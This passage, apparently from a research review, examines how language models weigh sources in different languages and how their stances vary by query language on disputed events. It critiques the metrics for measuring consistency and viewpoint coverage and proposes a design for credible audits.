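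Across all ten pairs, GPT-5.2's answers followed a language in 649 of 1,200 long tests. A model that picked names at random would appear to follow one language or the other in half of the tests, so this total alone is weak evidence. But random picks would favor the two languages equally often, whereas GPT-5.2's answers followed English 273 times and the other language 29 times when English was one of the two.

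The next table covers only the long tests in which GPT-5.2's answer followed a language.

| Source language | Share of tests it won | Question in the same language | Question in each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 97% | 87–90% |
| German | 63% | 82% | 48–68% |
| Chinese | 34% | 69% | 20–33% |
| Turkish | 33% | 70% | 20–28% |
| Russian | 24% | 67% | 9–20% |

English sources have an advantage whatever the language of the question, and sources in any language do better when the question is in that language too. If this carried over to the invented strike, models would lean toward the depot when asked in A and toward the market when asked in B, while English reports would have an advantage in both cases.

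Across all 12 models together, Russian still comes last, and in the long tests the estimated odds that a model follows English over Russian are between about 7 to 1 and 38 to 1. But Chinese does best in the long tests, with strong evidence of an advantage over German and English. Most of the 12 are small models, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite preference, following English over Chinese 72 times and Chinese over English 5 times. The models from Chinese developers behave much like the others, apart from a weak tendency to avoid English.

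It is unclear why Russian does so badly. The models could find names in all-Russian collections, so they evidently understood the text. Distrust of Russian news is an unlikely reason, since the Russian articles were machine translations of English ones. Östling and Kurfalı reject the Cyrillic alphabet as an explanation because Chinese also uses a non-Latin script and does well. But in the Chinese example they print, the invented names stay in Latin letters. If the Russian versions spell the names in Cyrillic, as Russian newspapers normally do, then a model answering in English has to transliterate names from the Russian articles, while it can copy them directly from the Chinese ones.

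### An invented festival and an invented war

Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025), in *Faux Polyglot*, used whole documents instead of single sentences. They wrote two accounts of an invented festival, with partly contradictory facts, and two accounts of an invented war, one from each side's point of view. Each model received both accounts of an event, in every combination of English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. They asked each of the 43 questions in all five languages, which makes 43 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5,375 answers per model. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024.

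On average, 42% of answers came from the version in the query language and 30% from the version in another language. Only 9% combined the two, and 20% matched neither.

The 9% figure is probably too low. Sharma and colleagues classified each long answer by measuring how closely it resembled an answer written from each version alone. An answer counted as combining both versions only if it closely resembled both. Otherwise, it was usually attributed entirely to the version it resembled more. A short, balanced summary might resemble each side's full account only moderately, and so be counted as coming from one of them.

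The preference for the query language depended on the question. When the researchers asked for everything about the festival, 57% of answers came from the version in the query language and 25% from the other. When they asked for a fact that only one version contained, the shares were 41% and 40%. A model will therefore use a document in another language if the question asks for something only that document contains. Someone who asked in English whether the depot in the invented strike was inside the market would have a good chance of getting the residents' account, but only a person who had already heard that account would think to ask.

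When neither version was in the query language, the models used English sources most (49%), followed by German (44%), Chinese (42%), Hindi (41%) and Arabic (40%). This order matches the amount of text available in each language, but the last three are too close to rank with much confidence. Moonshot's moonshot-v1-8k was built for Chinese, but even when the question was in Chinese, its answers came from the English version slightly more often than from the Chinese one (44% against 42%).

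Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Languages are Equal*, gave models eight documents in eight languages, each with a different answer to the same question. Unlike Östling and Kurfalı, they told the models to give every answer they considered correct. English answers still appeared most often overall, although GPT-4o sometimes favored the language of the question over English. When the question was in Portuguese, for example, its responses contained on average 48% of the text of the Portuguese answer and 36% of the English one.

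Repetition could offset the advantage of English. With Qwen2-7B, a small Alibaba model, an answer had to appear in three non-English documents to do about as well as an answer in one English document, and with GPT-3.5, in four. By that standard, the residents' answer, which appears in two C-language documents, would do worse than an answer in one English report. English answers did best when the English document came first.

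### Which sources get the credit

Readers who want to know whose account they are getting depend on the model to cite the right source. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cite a document less accurately when it is not in English. They had OpenAI's o3 write short reports answering everyday questions from English documents, with a numbered source after each sentence. They checked the citations and kept 792 sentences. They then gave another model the documents and one of these sentences, cut off just before the source number, and recorded which number the model gave the highest probability. In further runs, they translated the correct source and left the other documents in English.

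| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0% | 49.1% | 48.1% | 43.2% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.0% | 77.4% | 74.8% | 72.6% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 80.2% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

The percentages show how often the model chose the correct source, by the language of that source. Across all six models, accuracy fell by an average of 8 points for Spanish, 18 for Bengali and 24 for Swahili. It fell most when the translated document was in the middle of the list, where models tend to overlook information anyway. A residents' document in the middle of ten search results would be at a disadvantage because of both its language and its position.

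In another test, the models had two documents, only one of which answered the question. When that document was in another language and the unhelpful one was in English, accuracy was lower than when both were in English. So some of the errors were citations of an English page that didn't support the sentence citing it.

Ki and colleagues interpret these results as a preference for English, but the results also reflect how hard the matching is. The sentence was in English, and o3 had written it from the English text, so it probably shared wording with the original that a translation would lose. Matching the sentence to a Swahili document also requires a good understanding of Swahili. The researchers also used questions and reports in the other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct source was in the query language and the rest were in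 English, which both explanations predict.

The documents in these tests did not contradict one another, but a misplaced citation would be especially harmful when sources disagree. If an English answer cited an English news report for the residents' claim and the report did not contain it, a reader who checked might conclude that the model had made the claim up.

### Real disputes in 49 languages

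BordIRlines, the test on disputed territories by Li and colleagues, uses real Wikipedia passages in 49 languages, so it can show what happens when communities write their own accounts, which translations of English text cannot. Its 720 questions come from an earlier collection, BorderLines. For the version that searches all relevant languages, Li and colleagues compared the share of passages in the query language with the share of GPT-4o's citations that went to those passages.

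For low-resource languages, 27.7% of the passages were in the query language, and these typically received about 36% of the citations, which suggests a mild preference for passages in the query language. But the citation rates for individual languages ranged from 0 to 100%, compared with 20 to 60% for high-resource languages. A language's resource level doesn't explain every case. For questions in Korean, 54.7% of the passages were in Korean, but they received only 28.5% of the citations. For questions in traditional Chinese, 34.1% of the passages were in that language, and they received 44.9% of the citations.

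Li and colleagues take the wide range as a sign that low-resource languages are prone to large swings. Small samples may also explain it. The 720 questions average fewer than 15 per language, and a language relevant to only one or two disputes can easily end up near 0 or 100%.

Retrieved documents could override the query language. When the search returned only passages in a language other than the user's, the query language's usual effect on which claimant the models chose was reversed. For Crimea, GPT-4o-mini favored Russia without documents and Ukraine with them.

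Documents in several languages also made answers more consistent across query languages. On a 100-point consistency scale, Command-R scored 64.2 without documents, 74.3 with documents in the query language, and 78.7 with documents in all relevant languages. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.9 to 77.2 with documents in the query language alone. Li and colleagues conclude that worries about conflicts between languages may be overstated, at least with a source as reliable as Wikipedia.

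That conclusion goes too far, because searching all relevant languages gives users more of the same documents whichever language they use. Their answers should therefore become more alike even if the model never weighs the different accounts. Answers were most consistent when the model was given only English documents, which represent the fewest communities. For questions in English, 93.9% of the passages from the multilingual search were also in English.

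### The same text under different instructions

The query language can affect how a model reads a document as well as which document it uses. For the BordIRlines dispute over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, the search returned the same neutral English passage for questions in every language. When asked in Vietnamese, GPT-4o chose Vietnam and called its claims "well-established". When asked in Chinese, it chose China and wrote that China administers a large part of the islands as its own territory. The other passages retrieved may have contributed to this difference.

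*The Language You Ask In* (Smirnov, 2026) used a single source, the English text of a statement that Ukrainian civil society groups issued in May 2019, days after Volodymyr Zelensky became president. The statement listed "red lines" that they did not want him to cross, such as separate negotiations with Russia. In January 2026, Smirnov gave ChatGPT 5.2 a link to the text in two conversations, one in Russian and one in Ukrainian. Each time he asked for a translation, then a political analysis, then a description of the signatories and their interests.

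The two analyses agreed on the facts, including the date, the kinds of groups that signed and Zelensky's 73% of the vote, but their judgements differed sharply.

| Subject | Analysis in Russian | Analysis in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | "manifesto of limited sovereignty" | "political declaration of conditions of loyalty" |
| The signatories | "quasi-elite" | "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" |
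| Their role | "ideological supervision" | "normative restraint from below" |

Smirnov argues that the Russian analysis resembles the Russian state's account of Western-funded groups that overrule elected leaders. He doesn't treat the Ukrainian analysis as neutral, because its vocabulary comes from a liberal tradition that approves of such groups. He considers differences in training text the most plausible cause, but adds that post-training raters for different languages may hold different views.

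Smirnov used one document and one conversation per language, so chance could explain some of the contrast, as he acknowledges. He also asked ChatGPT to translate the document into Russian or Ukrainian before analyzing it, so a loaded word in the translation could have influenced the analysis. Asking for the analysis in a new conversation, without the translation, would test this.

A much larger study found far less influence. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) had six models label 1,000 Russian and Ukrainian posts about the war and 1,000 English news reports. The models had to say whether each post mentioned a human rights violation. The study kept the texts the same but gave the instructions in six or seven languages, including Lingala and Burmese, which produced 78,000 labels.

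The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Average F1 | Typical variation between instruction languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.05 |
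| Mistral 7B | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The study's text reports scores above 0.75 for the first four models, but its table lists 0.69 for GPT-4.1-mini. Nemkova and colleagues attribute the stability of these four to instruction training rather than size. Their evidence can't separate the two, because they describe all six models as instruction-tuned and the two unstable ones are small. Individual labels can also change while F1 stays stable. DeepSeek-V3's labels in every other language differed significantly from its English ones, even though its overall score hardly moved.

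The two studies gave their models very different amounts of freedom. Nemkova and colleagues allowed only yes-or-no answers, defined a violation, supplied examples and specified that destroying a military target did not count. In Smirnov's study, ChatGPT had no such rules for judging whether civil groups may set limits for a president, so its standard had to come from elsewhere. Smirnov's result fits this explanation, since the facts stayed the same and only the judgements changed.

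Even with a clear rule, the answer depends on the facts. Under that definition, the answer would be yes for a post about a strike on a market and no for a post about a strike on a weapons depot.

### Why the rankings of languages differ

Most of these studies find an advantage for English and for the query language, but they don't agree on how the other languages rank. The clearest case is Russian, which came far behind Chinese when models chose between two invented names. In the citation test by Ki and colleagues, accuracy fell less for Russian sources (9.7 points on average) than for Chinese ones (11.1). A general weakness in Russian, or distrust of it, should have appeared in both tests, so the poor result in the first is more likely due to something specific to the names, such as their spelling.

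Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, which is that the ranking depends on the type of question. They first asked six models questions in ten languages without any documents, then supplied evidence that contradicted the answers. They found that evidence in high-resource languages was the most persuasive on questions that required reasoning. On facts about named people and things, languages related to the query language had more influence, even if those languages had little text.

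This could explain why Sharma and colleagues, who asked many broad questions, found an order that follows resources, while Östling and Kurfalı, who asked only for names, did not. But the classification behind this explanation is shaky, because Zhao and colleagues count Bengali as high-resource in one part of their analysis and lower-resource in another. The three languages that did worst at correcting facts about names, Chinese, Japanese and Bengali, are the only ones of the ten that don't use the Latin alphabet. Spelling could not affect the answers to most of the reasoning questions, which needed only a yes or no. The difference that Zhao and colleagues attribute to related languages may therefore come partly from the difficulty of transferring names between scripts.

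If the type of question affects which language's sources a model follows, the model could draw different parts of one answer from sources in different languages. For example, it might take a commander's name from a source in a related language and the explanation of why a war began from a source in English.

Tests with invented facts also leave out an influence present in every real dispute, the answer the model would give without any documents. Zhao and colleagues measured how often models that had answered correctly kept their answers after reading one false document in the query language. They did so 13.4% of the time for facts about names and 28.4% for reasoning questions. A single document was usually enough to change the answer, which is consistent with the shift on Crimea in BordIRlines. But the models kept their answers more often on reasoning questions, and disputes over cause and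 blame also require reasoning.

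## Measuring whether a viewpoint stays the same across languages

Studies of language effects variously report reversed stances, gaps in death tolls, or scores such as Chupilkin's balance, so their results are rarely comparable. Each measure also misses something, and a small choice in method can halve or double the result.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is an agreement rate, the share of questions on which a model's answers match across languages. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the government's summaries of 48 Swiss referendums from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. The government publishes these summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the study did not depend on machine translations of the proposals, although the titles stayed in German.

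| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Votes on which all answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
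| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Grok and Qwen have the same score, but it means less for Grok, which voted no on nearly everything. If Grok's answers in the four languages had nothing in common except these yes rates, they would still all match on about 61% of votes. For Qwen the figure is about 12%. A standard correction for chance is

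corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0.57 for Grok and 0.81 for Qwen.

Barmettler leaves refused answers out of the comparison, which raises Mistral's consistency score. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, about 20 of 48, and on those votes three matching answers were enough to count as consistent. In German, it voted yes on 8 of the 48 proposals. Of the 28 or so it answered in Romansh, it voted yes on about 23 and no on about 5. The two languages can therefore match on at most 13 votes, 8 yes and 5 no. Mistral's score of 50% means 24 consistent votes, so it must have given no Romansh answer on at least 11 of them. If a refusal counted as a different answer, its score would be at most 27%.

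If a model refuses enough questions, the score becomes meaningless, because a single remaining answer automatically counts as full agreement. Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98% of the German questions.

The measured consistency also depends on how answers are combined across languages. Suppose a researcher asks a model how many civilians died in the invented strike, and it answers 0 in A, 40 in B, and 19 in both English and C. Only one of the six language pairs matches, so pairwise agreement is 17%. Under Barmettler's rule, which requires every answer to match, agreement is zero. Counting pairs would raise Mistral's 50% to between 67% and 75%, because when the four answers don't all match, a three-to-one split leaves half the pairs matching and a two-to-two split leaves a third.

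Neither rule records the size of a disagreement, so answers of 0 and 40 count the same as answers of 19 and 20. A single rate can also obscure which language accounts for the disagreement. Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian and on 54% to 65% in the other languages, and all three of its statistically significant differences involve Italian.

### Scores that show who benefits

An agreement rate doesn't show which side gains when the answers differ. BorderLines, the collection of questions on disputed territories, came with scores designed to show this. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) took 251 territories from a Wikipedia list and asked which claimant each belongs to, in the claimants' languages and in English. For 161 of them, the list names one controlling country, which serves as the reference answer. Every score is an average of comparisons,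 each worth 100 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Factual recall | The answer in English with the country in control |
| Controller score | The answer in the controlling country's language with the country in control |
| Non-controller score | The answers in the other claimants' languages with the country in control |
| Consistency | The model's answers in different languages with one another |

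If a model assigns Ceuta to Spain in English and Spanish but to Morocco in Arabic, its factual recall and controller score are 100 and its non-controller score is 0. The bias score combines the averages over all territories:

bias = 100 × (controller score − non-controller score) / non-controller score

A model that names the same country in every language has a bias of 0, but the models of the time were far from that. BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 71.6 in the controllers' languages and 36.9 in the others, for a bias of 94.2. A version trained to follow instructions had a bias of 37.1.

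Li and colleagues also tested whether an added instruction could change the bias of GPT-4, then among the strongest models.

| Instruction | Controller score | Non-controller score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely country | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| Begin "As a UN peacekeeper" | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2 |
| Begin "As a citizen of" the country whose language the question is in | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8 |

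The peacekeeper instruction halved the bias, mainly because GPT-4 named the country in control more often when asked in a rival claimant's language. A lower bias can therefore mean more agreement with whoever holds the land, which people living under an occupation may not see as an improvement. Because of the division in the formula, a ten-point gap also counts as 20 when the lower score is 50 but only 12.5 when it is 80, so a model can reduce its bias by favoring the country in control more in every language.

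Individual disputes didn't all follow the average. With the plain instruction, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. With the peacekeeper instruction, it chose Ukraine in both languages. For the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian, GPT-4 answered Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic with the plain instruction, but the peacekeeper instruction changed the Arabic answer to Syria. For territories without a single recognized controller, the peacekeeper instruction lowered consistency from 65.6 to 56.3. GPT-4 often added a note about the rival claim, but these notes don't affect the scores.

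### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so comparing only its top answers across languages can mislead. Suppose the question is whether the invented strike hit a depot or a market. If the model gives "depot" a probability of 51% in A and 49% in English, the top answers differ even though the probabilities are only two percentage points apart. If it gives "depot" 99% in A and 51% in English, the top answer is the same in both languages, which hides a difference of 48 points.

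Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used a measure that avoids this, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M as their average, it is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for completely opposed ones. The undecided model's divergence is about 0.0003, while the model that is certain in only one language has a divergence of 0.27. To compare several languages, Moore and colleagues find the set of probabilities that is closest on average to all of them and take the mean divergence from it.

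The study applied the same measure to rewordings of a question, to related questions on one topic, and to multiple-choice and open-ended versions, so readers can compare the effects of translating and rewording a question. Large models were about as consistent as people or more so, but they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The human participants answered only in English, so the study has no human baseline for translation, and it remains unknown how consistently a bilingual person would answer in two languages.

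### Locating a model's neutral point

People mostly read paragraphs, and none of these measures can score a paragraph. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, developed a method that can. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political topics, including immigration, gender and public transport. These are general topics, so the size of the effects may not carry over to contested events. For each combination of model, language and topic, the method works as follows:

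1. The model writes ten passages in favor of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. One request was for a news article about climate change, focusing on mitigation and supporting environmental policies.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector.
3. A logistic regression learns from the twenty argued passages to estimate the probability p that a passage is on the "in favor" side.
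4. Each neutral passage gets the score 2p − 1, which runs from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor). A passage with p = 0.8 scores 0.6.
5. The researchers repeat this with two more embedding models, put the three sets of scores on a common scale and average them. The average over the ten neutral passages is the neutral point.

For the invented strike, the ends of the scale would be the model's own versions of the two states' accounts, written in the language of the question, so no person would have to decide where the middle is. But a scale with two ends can't represent the residents' account, which blames both armies and might score as neutral.

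A neutral point is also relative, so it can move because the neutral passages changed or because the argued ones did. A slant that affects all thirty passages equally mostly cancels out.

With 2,464 neutral points from about 74,000 passages, Amayuelas and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the scores comes from each source.

| Source of variation | Share of all variance | Share of the systematic part |
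|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences among the ten passages of one combination | 88.0% | not included |

The language of the prompt matters about five times as much as the choice of model, but systematic differences make up only 12% of the variance. The other 88% is between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Random word choice doesn't explain this variation, because turning it off for five of the models hardly changed the share. The researchers attribute the variation to the wording of the ten prompts, which differed in genre, subtopic and phrasing. Some of it is probably also measurement noise, because each regression was fitted to only twenty passages and prompt effects shared by all models account for at most 45% of the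 variation.

Averages over all 11 models are much more dependable than results for a single combination. When the researchers split the ten passages into two halves, the averages correlated at 0.87 between the halves, and the single-combination results at 0.40.

Almost all of the language effect depends on the topic. The neutral points in Portuguese and Chinese are 1.2 units apart on public transport, but on most other topics the gap narrows or reverses. A developer therefore could not correct the language effect with one fixed adjustment per language.

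The small share for models seems to contradict Ko's results on Taiwan and those of Kim and Kim on territorial disputes, where the developer mattered more than the language. The method may explain the difference, because a Chinese model could write all its passages from a more pro-Beijing position than an American model and still have the same neutral point.

The study's second measure is an even-handedness grade for whether a model argues both sides equally well. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 12,318 pairs of passages, one for and one against, and graded 14.5% as uneven. Nearly all of these favored the "for" side. Every model was least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. Both passages in a pair were one-sided on request, so the grade measures how readily a model argues each case, not how balanced its neutral answers are. Models whose neutral point depended less on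 language tended to be more even-handed (correlation −0.65), but with only 11 models the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to −0.08.

### Five sources of error

**Translation.** All 11 models in the neutral-point study received the same phrases, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated from English. If the Thai word for "supporting" were slightly too strong, every model would shift in Thai, and the shift would look like an effect of the language. Each model's pattern across languages resembled the average of the other ten (a correlation of 0.61), but a shared mistranslation would also produce this result. An automated check flagged a possible reversal of meaning in 29 of the 225 translated words that tell a model which side to take. No human review has established how many of those 29 are wrong.

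Amayuelas and colleagues partly controlled for word choice by swapping one of these words for a synonym. This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model, so word choice would need an unusually large effect to explain the whole result. A full control would be a second, independent translation into each language. If the results from two Thai versions differ as much as those from Thai and English, the effect comes from the translation. Li and colleagues took a simpler precaution for BorderLines, translating one sentence pattern per language and inserting the names. All the questions in a language then share the same wording, but some contain grammatical errors.

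In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social scale. They varied the language, the instructions, the answer labels and the order of the options, sampling 300 combinations for each condition. Changing the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But a model that always picked the first option would land 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of the social scale, whatever the statements were. Reversing the order of the options in half the runs cancels this effect.

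Many studies set a model's randomness to zero so that repeated runs give the same answer. Debevc and colleagues found that this only hides the uncertainty, because the answer then depends more on small changes in the prompt. The better control is to ask each question in many wordings and average the answers. In the neutral-point study, real differences between languages make up about 8.8% of the variance for a single model, including differences specific to that model. Averaging over ten prompts would reduce the noise from 88% to 8.8%, so half of the apparent differences between languages would still be noise. With 40 prompts, the noise would fall to 2.2%, or a fifth of the apparent differences.

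Barmettler used one wording per language, but also gave the models more background on the same proposals, which provides a baseline for how much the prompt affects their answers. With the added background, the answers stayed the same on 81% to 96% of votes. Mistral's and Llama's answers varied far more between languages, so sensitivity to the prompt alone is unlikely to explain their results.

**Refusals.** Dropping refusals can also change a result in the other direction. When Amayuelas and colleagues removed every combination in which a model had refused a request, the share of systematic variance attributed to language rose from 62% to 69.5%. Researchers can control for this by publishing the refusal rate for each language and calculating the result both without refusals and with them counted as a separate answer.

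The share of passages rated even-handed depends on the judge model. On a shared set of pairs, Gemini graded 85.9% as even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini graded 97.2%, so Gemini's failure rate was five times as high. A third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own passages 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did. All three agreed on which topics were worst, so the ranking of topics is more trustworthy than the absolute rates. A credible study needs judges from different developers and a sample graded by native speakers, but the even-handedness grades have no such sample. The neutral-point scores were checked against human ratings, but only in four of the 16 languages. They correlated weakly with people's ratings of single passages (0.31 to 0.37, against 0.64 between two human raters) and better with topic averages (0.51 to 0.77).

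**Embedding noise.** Some studies compare texts across languages by the distance between their embeddings, and embedding models align some pairs of languages much better than others. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, measured this with the opening sections of Wikipedia articles in 20 languages. Even for concepts on which cultures hardly differ, such as chemical elements, numbers and colors, the average distance ranged from 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian to 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore subtracts a baseline:

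adjusted distance = distance for the concept − average distance for neutral concepts in the same two languages

Suppose a Hindi article and a Chinese article on the invented strike are 0.40 apart, while a Persian article and an Indonesian article are 0.25 apart. The Hindi-Chinese pair has the larger raw distance but the smaller adjusted distance, 0.01 compared with 0.14.

As a check, Chen calculated baselines from professional translations of identical sentences. These baselines ranked the language pairs similarly (correlations of 0.79 to 0.82), which suggests that most of the variation between pairs comes from the embedding model rather than the articles. After the adjustment, articles on religion differed most across languages and articles on science least under each of three embedding models, but religion was significantly above the baseline under only one. Among political articles, editions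 differed greatly on censorship but little on democracy.

Even an adjusted distance can't show whether two articles contradict each other or only emphasize different things. The neutral-point method avoids part of the alignment problem because each regression compares passages within a single language.

### Consistent answers can be wrong or unfair

A model that repeats one side's account in every language is perfectly consistent, and random answers can also look stable. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested gave answers that leaned in any given political direction only half the time, as random answers would. It landed near the center of the political compass under every persona they assigned it, which might be mistaken for steady moderation.

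Accuracy therefore needs its own check against outside evidence, as in Policy Genome's audits, but many contested questions have no such evidence. Barmettler compared the models' German votes with the actual results, and Grok matched only 60.4% of them despite its 83.3% consistency. Because a referendum has no correct answer, this comparison measures agreement with the Swiss majority rather than accuracy. Consistency doesn't guarantee fairness either, since a model could give the United Nations count but leave out the residents in every language.

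Some differences are harmless or even useful. An answer in C could use the local name for the town and skip background that every resident knows. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that a text on public transport may reasonably mention different institutions in Portuguese than in Chinese. Moore and colleagues add that a model meant to simulate a population should change its answers to represent that population.

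The measured differences would be easier to defend as cultural adaptation if they followed what speakers of each language think, but the evidence for that is mixed. Swiss voters in French-speaking and German-speaking regions often disagree, but the models' French and German answers did not differ on the same proposals. Amayuelas and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the neutral points and the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, on any of the 11 topics they could compare. Both tests were too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and Chupilkin did find one between models' ratings and public opinion of Russia. No consistency score can settle whether answers should match across languages.

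### A minimum design for a credible audit

An audit of how a model describes a contested event would need at least the following:

- **Questions chosen in advance.** The auditors fix the questions and the rules for a match before they collect any answers. They include a few undisputed questions, such as the date of the strike, to test how well the model understands each language.
- **Two translations.** Two native speakers translate the questions independently, and the auditors report the results for each version.
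- **Many wordings.** Each question appears in about 40 wordings per language, with the order of any options varied. The spread within one language is the baseline for differences between languages.
- **Visible refusals.** The report gives the refusal rate for each language and the score with and without refusals.
- **Separate scores.** Facts, verdicts and emphasis each get their own score for every pair of languages. Yes-or-no questions also need a correction for chance.
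- **Independent grading.** Two judge models from different developers grade the answers, and neither grades its own. Native speakers grade a sample in every language without seeing the judges' grades.
- **An accuracy check.** Where outside evidence exists, the auditors compare every answer with it and report the result separately from consistency.
- **Published material.** Readers can see all prompts and answers, the model version, the dates, and whether web search was on.

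None of the studies in this section meets every requirement on the list, though the cost of running the models is no obstacle. Ten questions about the invented strike, in four languages, with two translations per language and 20 wordings of each translation, would produce 10 × 4 × 2 × 20 = 1,600 answers per model, far fewer than Chupilkin collected. Finding two translators and several graders who read language C would be harder.

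## Measuring which viewpoints an answer covers

Consistency scores don't show which accounts an answer omits. Viewpoint coverage does, and calculating it takes four steps:

1. Compile the reference set.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Match each claim to the viewpoint it expresses, if any.
4. Divide the number of viewpoints that have a match by the number on the list.

The reference set for the invented strike has four viewpoints: those of A, B, the United Nations and the residents. An answer that gives the first three and attributes each to its source has a coverage of 3/4 = 0.75.

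Weighting each viewpoint by the number of documents that contain it changes the score to 0.98, because the three accounts appear in 70 + 20 + 8 = 98 of the hundred documents.

| Accounts in the answer | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, weighted by documents |
|---|---|---|
| UN | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| UN and A | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| UN, A and B | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| UN, B and residents | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

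The weighted score is almost perfect for an answer that omits the residents. It is much lower for one that omits the attacker, because A-language writers published ten times as many documents as C-language writers. Document counts measure how much each community publishes, which can differ greatly from how many people hold its view.

Equal weights also have a weakness, because the score depends on how finely the compilers divide the list. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models represent disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their opinion. If the compilers list the target and the death toll in the A account as separate viewpoints, the same answer covers four of five, and its score rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

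### Asking people whether an answer represents them

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether an answer covers their view. Their test, OvertonBench, takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views people consider acceptable in public debate. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matching the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person took three of 60 questions on politics and values, such as whether the government should tighten gun control or protect gun rights.

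For each question, participants wrote down their own view and rated answers from eight models on how well each one represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers used these votes to sort people into viewpoint groups, so that members of a group tended to agree and disagree with the same statements. A group counts as covered if its members give the answer a mean rating of at least 4:

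coverage of an answer = (groups with a mean rating of at least 4) / (all groups)

A model's score is its average coverage over the questions. The eight models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 0.35 and 0.41.

| | Equal weights | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best answer for each group from any of the eight | 0.69 | 0.77 |
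| Covering one group per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52, which a model would get by satisfying only the largest group on every question. The other seven models therefore often failed to represent even the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

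Small groups make the scores less certain. Each of the 1,208 participants answered three of the 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question. On gun control, one of the six groups contained about 5% of participants, or roughly three people, so a single rating could decide whether an answer covered that group. An answer that represented only this group and the largest one, with 61% of participants, would score 0.33 (2/6) if the groups were weighted equally and 0.66 if they were weighted by size.

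The threshold also differs from the researchers' initial definition, in which an answer covers a view if most people who hold it feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel represented, but their mean rating is 3.4, so the group counts as uncovered.

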